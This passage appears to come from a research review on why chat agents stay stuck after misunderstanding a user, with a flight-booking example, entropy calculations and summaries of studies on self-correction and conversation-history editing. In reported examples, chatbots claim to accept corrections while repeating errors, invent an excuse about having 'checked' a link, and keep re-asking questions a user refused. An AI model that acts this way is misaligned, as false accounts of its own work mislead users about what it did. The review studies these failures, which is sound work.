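| Restate the request clearly, keep the old replies | No better than trying again | Works | Often fails |
| Blank out the old replies, keep the user's words | No better than trying again | No better than trying again | Works |

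Unreliability is the best documented of the three, but it is closer to a description than a cause. Chance may determine whether a model guesses wrong early on, but not whether it can recover.

Liu and colleagues go further, arguing that when users leave out a detail, the information is absent from the conversation, and a larger model will only get better at guessing what the average user wants. This convincingly explains early guesses, but not failures at the end of Laban and Hayashi's conversations. By then the user has normally supplied every fact, and models that receive the same facts as a list do almost as well as they do with the original instruction. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the model usually has the facts by then, but argue that it fails to work out how the user wants to apply them.

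They do have good evidence against simple forgetting as the cause. Mem0, a system that stores facts from a conversation and retrieves them later, raised GPT-4o-mini's average score only from 53.6% to 56.5%. Their own remedy, which rewrites the conversation as a single clear request, helped far more. But it both clarifies the user's words and hides the model's old replies, so the improvement can't show whether the problem was a gap in understanding or inertia.

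Their claim that scale and better training can't close the gap is less secure. They say that models of every size in Laban and Hayashi's data lost about 60% of their performance, but this appears to be the share that the models kept, since the average loss was 39%. The loss also varied in their own tests on four of the six tasks. GPT-4o-mini lost 38% of its score, while GPT-5.2 lost 48%, falling from 92.7 to 48.5, which suggests that a newer model can do worse. But in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Luna lost less than the much older GPT-4o (0.137 compared with 0.193, on a scale from 0 to 1).

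For the test in the last row of the table, Li and colleagues also took finished conversations from five models on Laban and Hayashi's tasks, kept the user's messages, and replaced every reply except the last with "Acknowledged". The model then wrote its final answer again. The average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577, recovering only about a seventh of what the models had lost by moving from complete instructions to conversation.

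This small average combines large effects in both directions. On the tasks with right or wrong answers, blanking out the old replies turned 303 of 595 failed conversations (51%) into successes and 195 of 1,329 successful ones (15%) into failures. Scores rose by 0.223 for tool commands and fell by 0.133 for code, perhaps because earlier drafts of the code contain useful work. Old replies can evidently help as well as mislead, so the average understates the harm from misleading ones.

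Some of the rescued conversations might have succeeded on any second attempt. To check, Li and colleagues took 40 conversations with one model, Qwen3-14B, and regenerated the last reply with the model's earlier replies intact. Blanking out those earlier replies scored 0.358 higher than this retry. Luck therefore doesn't fully explain the improvement, at least in these conversations. Neither does unclear wording, since the user's messages were identical in both versions.

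Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone worse than the single-message version. In 64% of these conversations, at least one replacement improved the final score. Most individual replacements made no difference, but the harmful replies were no more common near the end of the conversation than earlier. Methods that compare only the last two answers, such as Chen and colleagues' similarity ratings, could therefore miss much of the influence of earlier turns.

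One version of Laban and Hayashi's experiment comes close to the test in the middle row. The user finished by restating all the requirements in a single message, with the old replies still in place. GPT-4o's average score on four tasks rose from 59.1 to 76.6, compared with 90.9 when it received the requirements as a list with no conversation before them. A clear restatement recovered about half of the difference, and GPT-4o-mini showed a similar pattern. Unclear wording can't easily explain the other half, because the requirements were the same in both cases. The length of the conversation is also an unlikely explanation, because Li and colleagues found that padding their neutral replies to the length of the originals made almost no difference.

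The evidence therefore favours a combination of causes. Models guess because the request is incomplete, and chance affects whether the guess is wrong. Their earlier replies then make some wrong guesses harder to abandon, even after the user has stated everything clearly.

But models also abandon things they should keep, so inertia can't be as indiscriminate as Chen and colleagues suggest. In Lachenmaier and colleagues' arithmetic study, a DeepSeek model gave up many correct answers when challenged. *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (2026) cites similar behaviour in clinical conversations, where models may drop a correct early assessment in favour of a later suggestion. In Neplenbroek and colleagues' experiment, hobbies that users mentioned later sometimes outweighed what they had first said about themselves.

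Most of this evidence comes from maths, programming and similar tasks, so it is less direct evidence of how false beliefs about a user persist than of how mistaken answers do. A better test for the flight agent would independently vary whether the user says only "no" or adds "I meant after six", and whether the earlier afternoon offers stay in the conversation. If the fuller correction works with or without the old offers, and "no" alone fails both ways, the problem is that the agent doesn't know what the user is rejecting. If the fuller correction works only when the old offers are removed, the problem is inertia.

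## Why do the agent's questions stop being useful?

The flight agent's questions about airline and price look productive, but no answer to them can lead to the right flight. We can see why if we treat the conversation as a search.

Morosini and colleagues start with a fixed set of candidates for what the user might want. The agent records a constraint from each exchange and considers only the candidates that satisfy all of them. If the agent misreads one answer, it can rule out what the user wants, and later answers can't bring it back because new constraints can only remove candidates.

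### Eight flights and three questions

Suppose there are eight flights, all equally likely to be the one the user wants. Four leave before 6 p.m. and four leave after. In each group, airlines A and B each have one cheap flight and one expensive flight. The user wants the cheap evening flight with airline A.

Pedrozo, Soares and de Oliveira (2026), in *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?*, measure uncertainty in bits. With N equally likely candidates, the uncertainty H is:

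H = log₂ N

Eight equally likely flights have an entropy H of 3 bits. The information gain of a question is how much its answer lowers H. If the answer rules out four of the eight flights, H falls from 3 to 2, a gain of one bit. Three questions that each split the remaining flights evenly, by time, airline and price, leave a single flight.

An agent has to choose its question before it hears the answer, so it needs the average gain over the possible answers. Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, use this quantity, called expected information gain, to train models to ask better questions. If a share p of equally likely candidates would lead to a "yes" and the rest to a "no", it equals:

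−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

An even split (p = ½) yields one bit, the most that a yes/no question can yield on average. Asking whether the user wants one particular flight out of the eight yields about 0.54 bits on average. Asking about the airline a second time yields nothing, because the answer would be the same for every flight still on the list. The question about aisle or window seats also yields nothing if every flight has both, because no answer would rule out a flight, even though the agent can't predict what the user will say.

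Now suppose the user says "Not before 6 p.m." and the agent records "before 18:00".

| Step | Flights on the agent's list | Agent's uncertainty | Is the right flight on the list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 3 bits | Yes |
| Misreads the departure time | 4 | 2 bits | No |
| Learns the airline | 2 | 1 bit | No |
| Learns the price range | 1 | 0 bits | No |

By its own measure, the agent has asked three perfect questions and is now certain. It then offers the cheap afternoon flight with airline A, which the user has to refuse.

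The calculation doesn't show that the right flight is missing from the list, because it assumes the flight is there and measures only how much the list has shrunk. The user's answers about airline and price don't show it either. They are true, and they fit the list, since airline A does have a cheap afternoon flight. Kriz and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their measure, which is exact for the possibilities that researchers specify but not necessarily for all the possibilities that matter.

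The answers about airline and price still have some value. If the agent corrected the departure time, it could use them to identify the right flight at once.

### When the user has refused every candidate

After the refusal, the agent has no candidates left. If the user has been consistent and a suitable flight exists, at least one recorded constraint must be wrong, but the agent can't tell which, because an error in the time, airline or price would fit the record equally well. Dropping the time constraint would bring back the cheap evening flight with airline A, dropping the airline would bring back the cheap afternoon flight with airline B, and dropping the price would bring back the expensive afternoon flight with airline A.

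A question about a new preference, such as stopovers, can't help at this point, because the agent has no flights left to choose between. It has to go back to something it already believes. It could:

- start again, which costs another three questions and may end in the same misreading;
- ask the user to confirm its constraints one at a time, which takes at most two checks if only one is wrong;
- drop a constraint without asking, which costs nothing in itself but leads to another refusal if the agent drops the wrong one.

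LOCI, the repair method Morosini and colleagues built on this model, decides whether to check or drop a constraint by estimating how likely it is to be wrong.

The agent would have learned less from an earlier refusal. If it had offered an afternoon flight right after the misreading and the user had refused, three other afternoon flights would have remained on its list, and it could reasonably have gone on to ask about airlines and prices. An agent that works this way may need several refusals before its record contains a contradiction. Even then, the user may have changed their mind, a possibility that the model does not include.

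An ordinary chatbot that keeps no explicit list of candidates may never detect that it has run out, and it can always generate another plausible question. The eight-flight example shows why such questions can't help, but it doesn't measure how well language models choose questions in practice.

### Question quality in guessing games

In Twenty Questions, one player thinks of something and the other tries to work out what it is by asking yes/no questions. The game suits research on question quality because researchers can count the possibilities that remain after each answer. None of the experiments described here deliberately gave the agent a false assumption, so they show how useful its questions are under better conditions than the flight agent had.

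Pedrozo and colleagues had models guess one of the world's 40 most populous cities within 30 turns. Copies of a small model, Qwen3-8B, answered the questions and removed eliminated cities from the list. The guessing model saw either the remaining cities before each question or, as in an ordinary conversation, only the previous questions and answers. Each model played 120 games under each condition. Identifying one of 40 cities takes 5.32 bits of information, so about six questions that each halve the list would be enough.

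| Guesser | Reasons before asking | Wins, list visible | Bits per turn, list visible | Wins, list hidden | Bits per turn, list hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 100% | 0.64 | 81% | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-8B | No | 77% | 0.42 | 8% | 0.17 |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 100% | 0.65 | 94% | 0.41 |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | No | 100% | 0.70 | 10% | 0.14 |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | Yes | 100% | 0.78 | 93% | 0.42 |

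Hiding the list made every model's questions less informative, and reasoning made a large difference to the Qwen models. The 8% result is odd because Qwen3-8B gained an average of 4.95 of the 5.32 bits in those games. This narrowed the list to the equivalent of one or two cities, but the model usually kept asking questions until it ran out of turns. The instructions may have contributed, because they told the guesser to avoid questions that revealed the target, even though it could win only by naming the city. But Llama had the same instructions and won 81% of its games, so the instructions can't be the whole explanation.

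Pedrozo and colleagues also extracted the questions the reasoning models considered but did not ask. With the list hidden, Qwen3-8B considered almost ten questions per turn and picked the most informative one 19% of the time. Its chosen questions gained 0.41 bits on average, while the best ones it considered would have gained 0.94. This comparison somewhat understates how well the model chose, because it ranks questions by the gain they would actually have produced, so an unlikely guess that happens to be right counts as the best choice. With the list visible, the best questions averaged more than one bit, which exceeds the expected gain of any yes/no question chosen without knowing the answer.

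In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Flash on a wider range of tasks. They first examined whether models know how much information is missing. Suppose an agent knows only that an animal can swim and is a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. To be able to identify any of the four, the agent needs three facts: whether the animal has gills, whether it lays eggs and whether it has feathers.

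On logic problems with missing facts, the models almost always recognised that they needed more information. But when two facts were missing, they underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it. When asked to name the missing facts, no model chose exactly the right pair in more than 40% of problems.

The models asked for one fact at a time, decided for themselves when to answer, and often stopped asking before they had enough. Across models, the correlation between success and the number of turns taken rose from 0.19 to 0.66 as more facts were missing from the problem. A long run of questions therefore doesn't by itself show that an agent is stuck in a loop, and many of these models would have done better to ask more.

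A poor first question usually did little harm. When a model's first question missed the facts it needed but its second didn't, the model got enough information almost as often as when it started well, with a gap within five percentage points for 12 of 14 models. But a poor question wastes a turn, while the flight agent's misreading removes the right flight from its list, so these results are weak evidence of how easily the flight agent could recover.

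In Twenty Questions, Huang, Zhang and colleagues found that uncertainty fell quickly at first and then often levelled off. The models were good at eliminating most possibilities but poor at distinguishing between the few that remained, and their later questions were more likely to have no clear yes or no answer. An agent can therefore ask weak questions late in a conversation without having made a false assumption.

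The models also differed in how well they used the answers. When Huang, Zhang and colleagues gave the same completed dialogue to several models, the stronger ones identified the target more reliably. An agent can therefore ask good questions, understand each answer and still fail to combine them.

The order of questions also matters when one answer determines what to ask next. In tasks built from clinical guidelines, for example, the right examination for pelvic pain depends on whether the pain is acute or chronic. Models that asked in the wrong order gave less accurate final answers, even when they collected every fact they needed. An agent that misread whether the pain was acute or chronic could then ask a series of questions suited only to the other condition, although the experiment did not test this.

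### Settling on a diagnosis too early

Fang and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, studied how soon models commit to an answer. They turned 1,035 written medical cases into conversations that revealed the evidence piece by piece, and tested 11 models on them. In one version, the model saw the diagnostic question and its multiple-choice options at the start, and was told to wait to answer until it had enough information. In the other, the question came only after all the evidence.

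When the question came first, more than 55% of first answers came within the first two turns. On 600 cases from a set of medical exam questions, GPT-5-mini's first answer was right 76.5% of the time, compared with 95.0% when the question came last. Med42-70B, a model trained for medicine, almost always answered before seeing any of the evidence. Its first answers were right 38.5% of the time, compared with 79.0% when it had to wait. Claude Sonnet 4.6 seldom guessed at the start, but in 21.7% of these cases it never gave an answer.

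Laboratory results were especially likely to trigger an answer. Fang and colleagues moved them to different points in ten-turn cases and recorded when GPT-5-mini first answered. It answered immediately in 75% of cases when the results came in the second turn, compared with 14% when they came in the fifth and 8% when they came in the tenth. These percentages are consistent with a sample of only 36 cases, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the difference is large.

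GPT-5-mini corrected most of its early mistakes. By the end of the exam cases, its accuracy had risen to 94.8%. It had changed a wrong answer to a right one in 20.0% of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 1.7%. This is more evidence against a strong form of contextual inertia, at least for this model. But Qwen2.5-3B, a much smaller model, replaced right answers with wrong ones more often than the reverse.

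The test also makes recovery easier than it would be for the flight agent. The correct diagnosis is always among the options, so the model can still choose it after a wrong first answer, and the model receives the remaining evidence whatever its current diagnosis. An agent that interviews a patient has to ask for evidence, so if it settles on the wrong illness early, it may never ask about the symptom that would lead it to change its diagnosis.

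### Repeated questions in customer service

*Towards Proactive Information Probing* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies questions that annoy users. Its chatbots answered finance questions while trying to obtain a particular piece of information that the company wanted. In one conversation, a simulated user asked about cash flow in 2013. The chatbot answered, then asked how much money a company could deduct from its future income tax. The user declined to answer and changed the subject. The chatbot answered the new question, then asked about the tax deductions again, and the user declined again.

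Repeating a question that the user has refused to answer differs from asking for an airline that the user has already named. The chatbot still didn't have the answer, so the question could have been informative if the user had been willing to reply. But the chatbot didn't treat the refusal as a sign that the user was unwilling.

To find out what went wrong more generally, Huang, Jiang and colleagues examined the 100 conversations with the lowest satisfaction scores. GPT-5 named up to two causes for each, and the researchers grouped similar causes together. One PhD student then checked and refined the groups:

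- In 44%, the chatbot failed to identify key information, dates or what the user wanted.
- In 25%, it stuck to its preset target and neglected the user's questions or changes of interest. Huang, Jiang and colleagues call this goal inflexibility.
- In 17%, it ignored explicit refusals and repeated its questions.
- In 14%, it failed to adapt to changes of topic or to steer the conversation towards its target.

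The figures add up to 100% even though each conversation could have two causes, so they may be shares of all the causes named rather than of the 100 conversations. Either way, they are not rates for customer-service conversations in general, because these were the 100 with the worst satisfaction scores. The score averaged how naturally the chatbot's questions fitted the conversation and how often users accepted them, rather than using any user's overall rating. Choosing the worst 100 by this score would therefore tend to favour conversations in which the chatbot repeated unwelcome questions.

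The 44% figure comes closest of the four to measuring false assumptions about the user, but it also includes errors about facts and dates. The 25% mostly concerns a goal that the company gave the chatbot, which the chatbot could pursue too persistently even when it understood the user. The analysis also doesn't show how often a misunderstanding and repeated questions occurred in the same conversation, the combination that matters for the flight agent.

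### Repeated actions on websites

*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens after an agent has already repeated itself. This is evidence about agents' actions, not their beliefs about users.

Researchers ran agents on imitation websites and looked for cases where an agent had repeated an ineffective action. One agent, searching for an order from April 2023, clicked three times on a button that didn't exist. Before the first click it said it needed to go to page 2, before the second back to page 1, and before the third to page 2 again. It kept changing its reason for the same action, much as a dialog agent might give a new reason for each unsuitable flight it offers.

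Zhang, Sun and colleagues saved the history at the third or sixth repetition, gave it to a range of models and asked each for the next action. Another model, o4-mini, gave an agent 0 if it repeated the action, 1 if it did something else without noticing the repetition, and 2 if it noticed and changed course.

Llama 3.1 70B repeated the action in 59% of cases, GPT-4o in 35%, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 33% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 23%. These rates combine the histories with three and six repetitions, so they don't show whether a longer loop is harder to leave. They also don't show how often models get into loops on their own, because every history already contained one. All of these models date from 2024 or 2025. o4-mini's judgments matched human judgments in only about 76% of a sample from across the benchmark.

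The test still shows that a history of obvious failure did not reliably make these agents change course.

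## Can the agent find and fix its own mistake?

To recover, the flight agent has to notice that something is wrong, work out that the departure time is the problem, and replace "before 18:00" with "not before 18:00". *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) calls these steps detection, localization and correction, and treats them as separate abilities. Whichever step fails, the agent offers another afternoon flight, so the failures look the same to the user.

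A model can review its work unaided, which researchers call intrinsic self-correction, or after feedback such as an error message, a search result or a user's objection. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) points out that improvement after outside feedback doesn't show that a model could have found the mistake alone.

### Reviewing an answer without help

Self-Refine, a method that Madaan and colleagues introduced in 2023, has a model write an answer, criticise it and then rewrite it. Later that year, Huang, Chen, Mishra and colleagues found that models often failed to fix their own reasoning without sufficiently informative outside signals, according to *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026). *Reflective Recovery* (2026) cites later studies in which self-correction lowered scores on harder benchmarks. This can happen when a model is poor at telling which of its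 answers are right, because it then changes some correct ones.

Checking seems to be harder for models than rewriting, which would explain why, as Morosini and colleagues noted, they can often fix an error once told where it is. In some experiments in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), a perfect checker told the model whether its answer was right, so the model only had to find and fix the error. The paper's method has the model write its reasoning as separate steps, pick the step that went wrong and restart from the last correct one. Across eight models and six benchmarks, this worked better than reviewing one continuous chain of reasoning, and larger models located errors more precisely. An agent that lists its constraints separately could search them for the mistake in a similar way.

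More accurate models are not always better at correcting themselves. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, GPT-3.5 and a Claude model fixed their own errors unaided 1.6–1.7 times as often as a stronger DeepSeek model. The proposed explanation is that stronger models make fewer shallow errors, so the errors they do make are harder to fix. With so few models, the comparison is weak evidence of a general rule.

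Reasoning models have changed the findings on self-correction since 2023. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested whether such models could recover from errors planted in their reasoning. On grade-school maths problems, models from the DeepSeek-R1 family reached the right final answer in 55–78% of cases without correcting the planted error in their written reasoning. They corrected it in writing in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B recovered with a written correction in 42.7% of the grade-school problems and 81.9% of a more advanced set. It got a further 20.1% and 10.8% right, respectively, without a written correction.

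These models can therefore recover from a wrong step without anyone pointing it out, although their written reasoning may not show it. A maths problem, however, contains everything a model needs to find the error, as does the flight conversation. But when two agents have wrongly assumed that they share a time zone, rereading the conversation cannot reveal the right one. It can only show that nobody has stated it, and then the agent has to ask.

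The closest test of a false belief about a person is *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a case study in which six frontier models misjudged authors' ages from their writing. It compared each model's explanation of its error with that model's accuracy and confidence in other sessions, and found that they did not always match. A plausible explanation of a mistake is therefore poor evidence that the model will get it right next time. The models also appeared more competent when choosing between fixed options than when answering freely about the same material. An agent might likewise be better at choosing which of three listed constraints is wrong than at finding the problem unprompted, though the study did not test this.

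### Errors that survive a second look

In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) examined what makes a model change a wrong answer. In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, answered 200 short-answer trivia questions and got 119 right and 81 wrong. Tran then kept each first answer fixed and varied the user messages that followed.

| User's second message | Wrong answers fixed (of 81) | Right answers lost (of 119) |
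|---|---|---|
| Asks the model to answer again | 0 | 5 |
| Says the answer is correct and asks again | 2 | 8 |
| Says "I think that's wrong" | 12 | 71 |
| States the right answer | 57 | 10 |
| Says the model is wrong and gives the right answer | 65 | 15 |
| States a plausible wrong answer | 1 | 77 |
| Says the model is wrong and gives a plausible wrong answer | 0 | 30 |

The request to answer again included an instruction to keep the first answer unless the model was sure it had been wrong, which may have discouraged changes. But with a shorter request, "Again, briefly", the model fixed only four errors. Some answers first scored as right were scored as wrong after the user supplied the right answer, and Tran attributes at least 80% of these losses to the automatic scoring.

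"I think that's wrong" is the message most like the flight user's refusal. It made the model much more willing to change its answer without indicating what the new answer should be, and accuracy fell from about 60% to 30%. Giving the model the right answer worked almost as well without also telling it that it was wrong. The model also readily accepted false answers, so accepting the right ones doesn't show that it recognised them as right.

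Tran then looked at the 81 answers (to 80 different questions, since one appeared twice) that were still wrong after the model had answered twice. Asking it to answer again had fixed one error by the third turn, two by the fifth and three by the tenth. Starting a new chat with only the original question fixed none. When Tran let the model abstain, it declined to answer 94% of these questions, but also 62% of those it had answered correctly twice. The few answers it still gave to the 81 were all wrong, so the option to abstain corrected no errors.

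Supplying the right answer on the third turn fixed 75–95% of the errors, depending on the wording. Even a tentative suggestion fixed 79%. The model was copying the supplied answer in some of these cases, but probably not all. When Tran supplied an alternative name for the right answer, the model recovered in 77% of cases and used that exact name in only about half of those recoveries.

Tran generally set the model to always pick the most likely next word, so the same question in a new chat would tend to get the same answer. The fresh-chat result shows that the error didn't depend on the earlier conversation, but it doesn't show what a fresh attempt with some randomness would achieve.

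The overall pattern held in larger samples. Tran set a threshold of 15% in advance and tested a second set of questions with the same model, as well as Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and the larger Qwen2.5-32B. Under the planned scoring, no message that left out the right answer reached the threshold with any of them. The scoring overstated how well supplying the answer worked for Mistral, because it could accept a reply that mentioned the right answer but rejected it. When a model scored Mistral's full replies, one of Mistral's two repair rates fell from 72% to 55% and the other from 71% to 25%.

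In a further test, Tran gave four models one sentence from documents related to the question. Sentences that contained the right answer fixed 67–76% of the persistent errors. Sentences without it fixed 2–12%, and they also reduced accuracy to between 30% and 78% on questions the models had previously answered correctly. Giving an agent more text can therefore make it less accurate when the text doesn't contain the missing fact.

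All of this concerns factual answers from small or mid-sized models, not beliefs about users. A model that has learned a wrong fact may not have learned the right one, and asking again gives it no new information. The flight agent, by contrast, can reread what the user said. The user also knows the right departure time, while people asking trivia questions usually don't know the answer. Accepting whatever answer the user gives is therefore risky for trivia but usually sensible for the user's own preferences.

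Tran did not test step-by-step reconsideration and does not claim it would fail. In a smaller test on maths problems with short answers, telling the agent "Try again" fixed 10.3% of the errors that remained after a first re-ask, while giving it the right answer fixed 43.7%.

### Noticing a problem without acting on it

Tran's measurements suggest that Qwen2.5-7B had some information about which of its answers were wrong. On its first answers, the model's stated confidence had about a 56% chance of being higher for a right answer than for a wrong one, where guessing would give 50%. When Tran instead asked the model whether the proposed answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true" as the confidence rating, the figure was 85%. An agent that relies on its stated confidence may therefore miss errors that another measure would catch, at least with this model.

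Models can also mention a problem and carry on regardless. In the study of unanswerable maths questions by Lachenmaier and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the underlying problem in about 70% of its wrong answers, and GPT-4o in about 60%. These percentages are approximate because they come from an automatic classifier with 75% accuracy. Similarly, the flight agent could remark that the user seems unhappy with the flights and still go on to ask about seats.

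Models also seem worse than people at noticing when a conversation has gone wrong. In the room-description experiment by Sikarwar and colleagues, human pairs that went wrong recovered 79% of the time, compared with 28% for the best model, Gemini 3 Pro with reasoning, and 8% for Qwen3-VL-32B. Another model, which saw the correct answer, judged which conversations had gone wrong and recovered, so final accuracy may have influenced its judgments. The errors were also about furniture and directions rather than about a user. Still, the gap is large, and these pairs had no user to tell them that they had gone wrong.

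### How users say that an agent is wrong

People give chatbots very different amounts of help with a correction. Erdal (2025), in *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister*, searched WildChat, a collection of almost a million real conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. Erdal's master's thesis identified 24 conversations in which a user pursued an error over several turns, and analysed six in detail. Users responded to errors in four main ways:

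- They contradicted the chatbot, as in "isn't it 8758 not 11195?" about an asteroid's number.
- They tested it with a question to which they already knew the answer.
- They suggested a reason for the error, as in "did you hallucinate?"
- They complained, as in "wrong again. I have to find it myself."

An agent can learn from a complaint that something is wrong, but not what to change. The asteroid correction identified the error and included the right number, but some users contradicted the chatbot without giving the answer. One user quoted a hymn and rejected the chatbot's first two guesses at its title with "thats not the right song" and "thats wrong". The chatbot apologised each time and confidently named another wrong hymn. When the user gave the title in capital letters, the chatbot apologised again and denied that the words came from that hymn.

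Users sometimes correct an agent without saying "no". According to *On the use of expectations for detecting and repairing human-machine miscommunication*, Italian callers to the DIALOGOS train information system very often corrected it just by repeating themselves more loudly. Typed text doesn't convey loudness, so an agent can easily miss a repetition meant as a correction. One of Erdal's users asked for a paragraph about a Canadian court case, received a false account of it and replied with only the name of the case. The chatbot then gave much the same false account.

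Even a clear correction may not be enough for the agent to fix its mistake. Balaraman and colleagues showed crowd workers ambiguous questions, each with an answer to the wrong interpretation, and asked them to write the user's next message. For example, if the user asks for the name of the princess in *Frozen* and the system answers Elsa, the user might reply "no I mean the name of the younger sister". The researchers collected two corrections for each of 3,305 questions.

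They then tested GPT-3 by comparing its reply to the correction with its answer when they asked the intended question directly. They left out questions that the model couldn't answer directly, so missing knowledge couldn't explain a failure. The two answers matched in 11.7% of cases, or 31.9% when they first showed the model ten examples of corrections. The test was strict, since "Ministry of Information" didn't match "British Ministry of Information", but many of the mismatched answers were completely different.

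GPT-3 did much better when asked to rewrite the original question in light of the correction. Two of the researchers rated how well the rewritten questions avoided the misunderstanding, and gave them an average of 4.56 out of 5. So the model could often work out what the user meant, even though it frequently failed to give the matching answer. GPT-3 is very old, and the experiment doesn't show how often current models fail this way, but it does suggest that an agent could check its understanding by restating the corrected request before acting on it.

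A user's correction can also mislead the agent if it is wrong. When Lachenmaier and colleagues asked "Shouldn't it be 36?" about unanswerable maths questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 36 in 1,127 cases. It also corrected fewer of its wrong answers after this question than after ones that suggested no number. GPT-4o did not tend to adopt 36, but it also rarely corrected its mistakes. An agent that keeps its assumptions whatever the user says would be no better at booking flights than one that changes them at every hint of doubt.

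### When an agent apologises and carries on

The user who asked about the court case eventually started a new chat, but the errors continued. The case concerned Nancy B., a lucid woman who asked doctors to disconnect her respirator. When the user said the case was about the right to withdraw medical care, the chatbot apologised, agreed and then described a woman in a vegetative state whose husband wanted to let her die. The user replied that Nancy B. had made the choice herself. The chatbot thanked the user, said "You are correct" and described her as in a coma and unable to make decisions.

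The chatbot said it accepted both corrections but contradicted the second one in the same sentence. Language models learn from human text and from training that rewards polite, helpful replies, so they are likely to apologize when a user complains, whether or not they have changed their interpretation. But *Repairs in a Block World* (2024), which tests how models that process images handle corrections, describes repair as almost always a focused revision of the representations the model has already built. For the flight agent, that means replacing the departure time and keeping the airline and price.

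Erdal describes an experiment by Pütz and Esposito (2024) in which a chatbot apologised both when it corrected a mistake and when it repeated it. They asked whether 9791 is a prime number, and the chatbot wrongly said no. When asked "Are you sure?", it apologised and gave the right answer, but when asked "Are you now sure?", it apologised again and went back to the wrong one. The explanations that come with apologies can also be false. In another of Erdal's conversations, a chatbot that had given three broken links suggested that the link might have changed since it "last checked", although it had never checked any link.

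The agent's next action is a better sign of correction than an apology. An apology followed by another question about seats doesn't show that the agent has corrected its mistake. But if the flight agent says "So you want to leave at six or later?" and then offers only evening flights, it has applied the correction to its search. An agent that apologises and repeats its previous question has not completed even the second step, because it still treats that question as the right one to ask.

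The correction also has to last. The chatbot described Nancy B.'s case correctly only after the user pasted in about 175 words from a reliable account, which said that her family had come to accept her wish. In its next paragraph, on the moral questions in the case, the chatbot wrote that her parents had disagreed with her decision, repeating a claim it had already made twice. The user then asked for a version that didn't mention the family, and the chatbot wrote one.

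These conversations illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is. Erdal found 19 of the 24 by searching for chatbots that apologised twice in a row, which partly explains why apologies are so frequent. Most of the errors were also about facts and web links, which newer chatbots can often look up. But an agent can't look up what its user meant, so to correct a misunderstanding it still has to rely on what the user says and revise the right assumption in response.

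## Does deleting or rewriting earlier turns free the agent?

The flight agent's conversation history contains the user's "Not before 6 p.m." and several of the agent's own offers of afternoon flights. If those offers help sustain the misreading, removing them should weaken it. Li and colleagues found some support for this idea, but blanking out the old replies also turned some successes into failures.

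The methods differ mainly in how much of the conversation they delete. They range from only repeating what the user has said, which deletes nothing, to restarting, which deletes everything.

### Repeating the user's words

Laban and Hayashi's conversations in which the user finished by restating every requirement are called the recap condition. In another condition, snowball, the user repeated all the earlier facts in every message and added one more. Both conditions left the model's old replies in place. The average scores on four tasks were:

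| Model | Piece by piece | Snowball | Recap | List of pieces | Complete instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.4 | 61.8 | 66.5 | 84.4 | 86.8 |
| GPT-4o | 59.1 | 65.3 | 76.6 | 90.9 | 93.0 |

Recap recovered 44% of the performance GPT-4o-mini lost compared with receiving the complete instruction, and 52% of what GPT-4o lost. Snowball recovered 31% for GPT-4o-mini and 18% for GPT-4o. Laban and Hayashi give 15–20% for snowball, which fits GPT-4o but understates the benefit for GPT-4o-mini.

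Snowball did worse than recap, even though its last message contains the same facts. One possible reason is that recap gave the model an extra attempt after the user had supplied everything, and the scoring counted the best attempt.

Recap is also hard to use in practice, as Laban and Hayashi point out, because software can't know which message will be the user's last. It could add a recap after every message, but that is roughly what snowball does. A user could write a recap after a bad offer, but if it repeats "Not before 6 p.m." in the same words, the agent may misread it the same way again.

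### Letting the user edit the history

*Mutable Transcripts* (Barry and Hines, 2026) presents a chat interface that lets users change the conversation history. The user switches to an "Edit History" mode and types an instruction, and the model rewrites the whole transcript to fit, including its own replies. In one test task, the user asks about Ireland's GDP in 2021, then realises they meant Iceland, and then 2022. An ordinary chat keeps the Irish figures in its history, but after these edits the conversation reads as if the user had asked about Iceland in 2022 from the start.

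Barry and Hines tested the interface with 17 people, 15 of whom worked in research or software development. Each participant followed scripts for three tasks, with and without the editing mode. They rated the edited conversations as cleaner, clearer and easier to correct. With editing, they were also more confident that the chatbot would follow the new constraints and less inclined to start a new chat.

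The study didn't measure whether the chatbot's later answers were better. Some of the ratings are unsurprising, since a transcript looks cleaner once the model has removed the outdated parts. Several participants worried about losing useful information from the original.

The GDP task is also easier than the flight user's problem, because the GDP user made the mistake and knew exactly what to change. The flight user sees only unsuitable offers and questions about seats, and can't edit out a misreading they haven't noticed.

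Existing chat services offer more limited options. According to Barry and Hines, Gemini lets users edit only their latest message, while ChatGPT and Claude let them edit an earlier one and continue in a new branch. Branching from the misread message would leave out the bad offers and keep everything before it, but the user would have to give the later answers again. When correcting a chatbot, 35% of the participants said they edited earlier messages, while 94% said they sent a follow-up message.

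### Removing the agent's replies

In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang and colleagues took 350 real conversations with chatbots and had four models, including GPT-5.2, write replies from different amounts of the history. GPT-5 then compared each reply with one written from the full history. In the table, a model counts as matching the full history if it did better, about as well or only slightly worse.

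| What the model saw besides the current message | Models matching full history on quality | Models matching it on staying on topic |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages, with each reply cut to one sentence | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Only the last exchange | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| User's messages, with no replies | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Nothing | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

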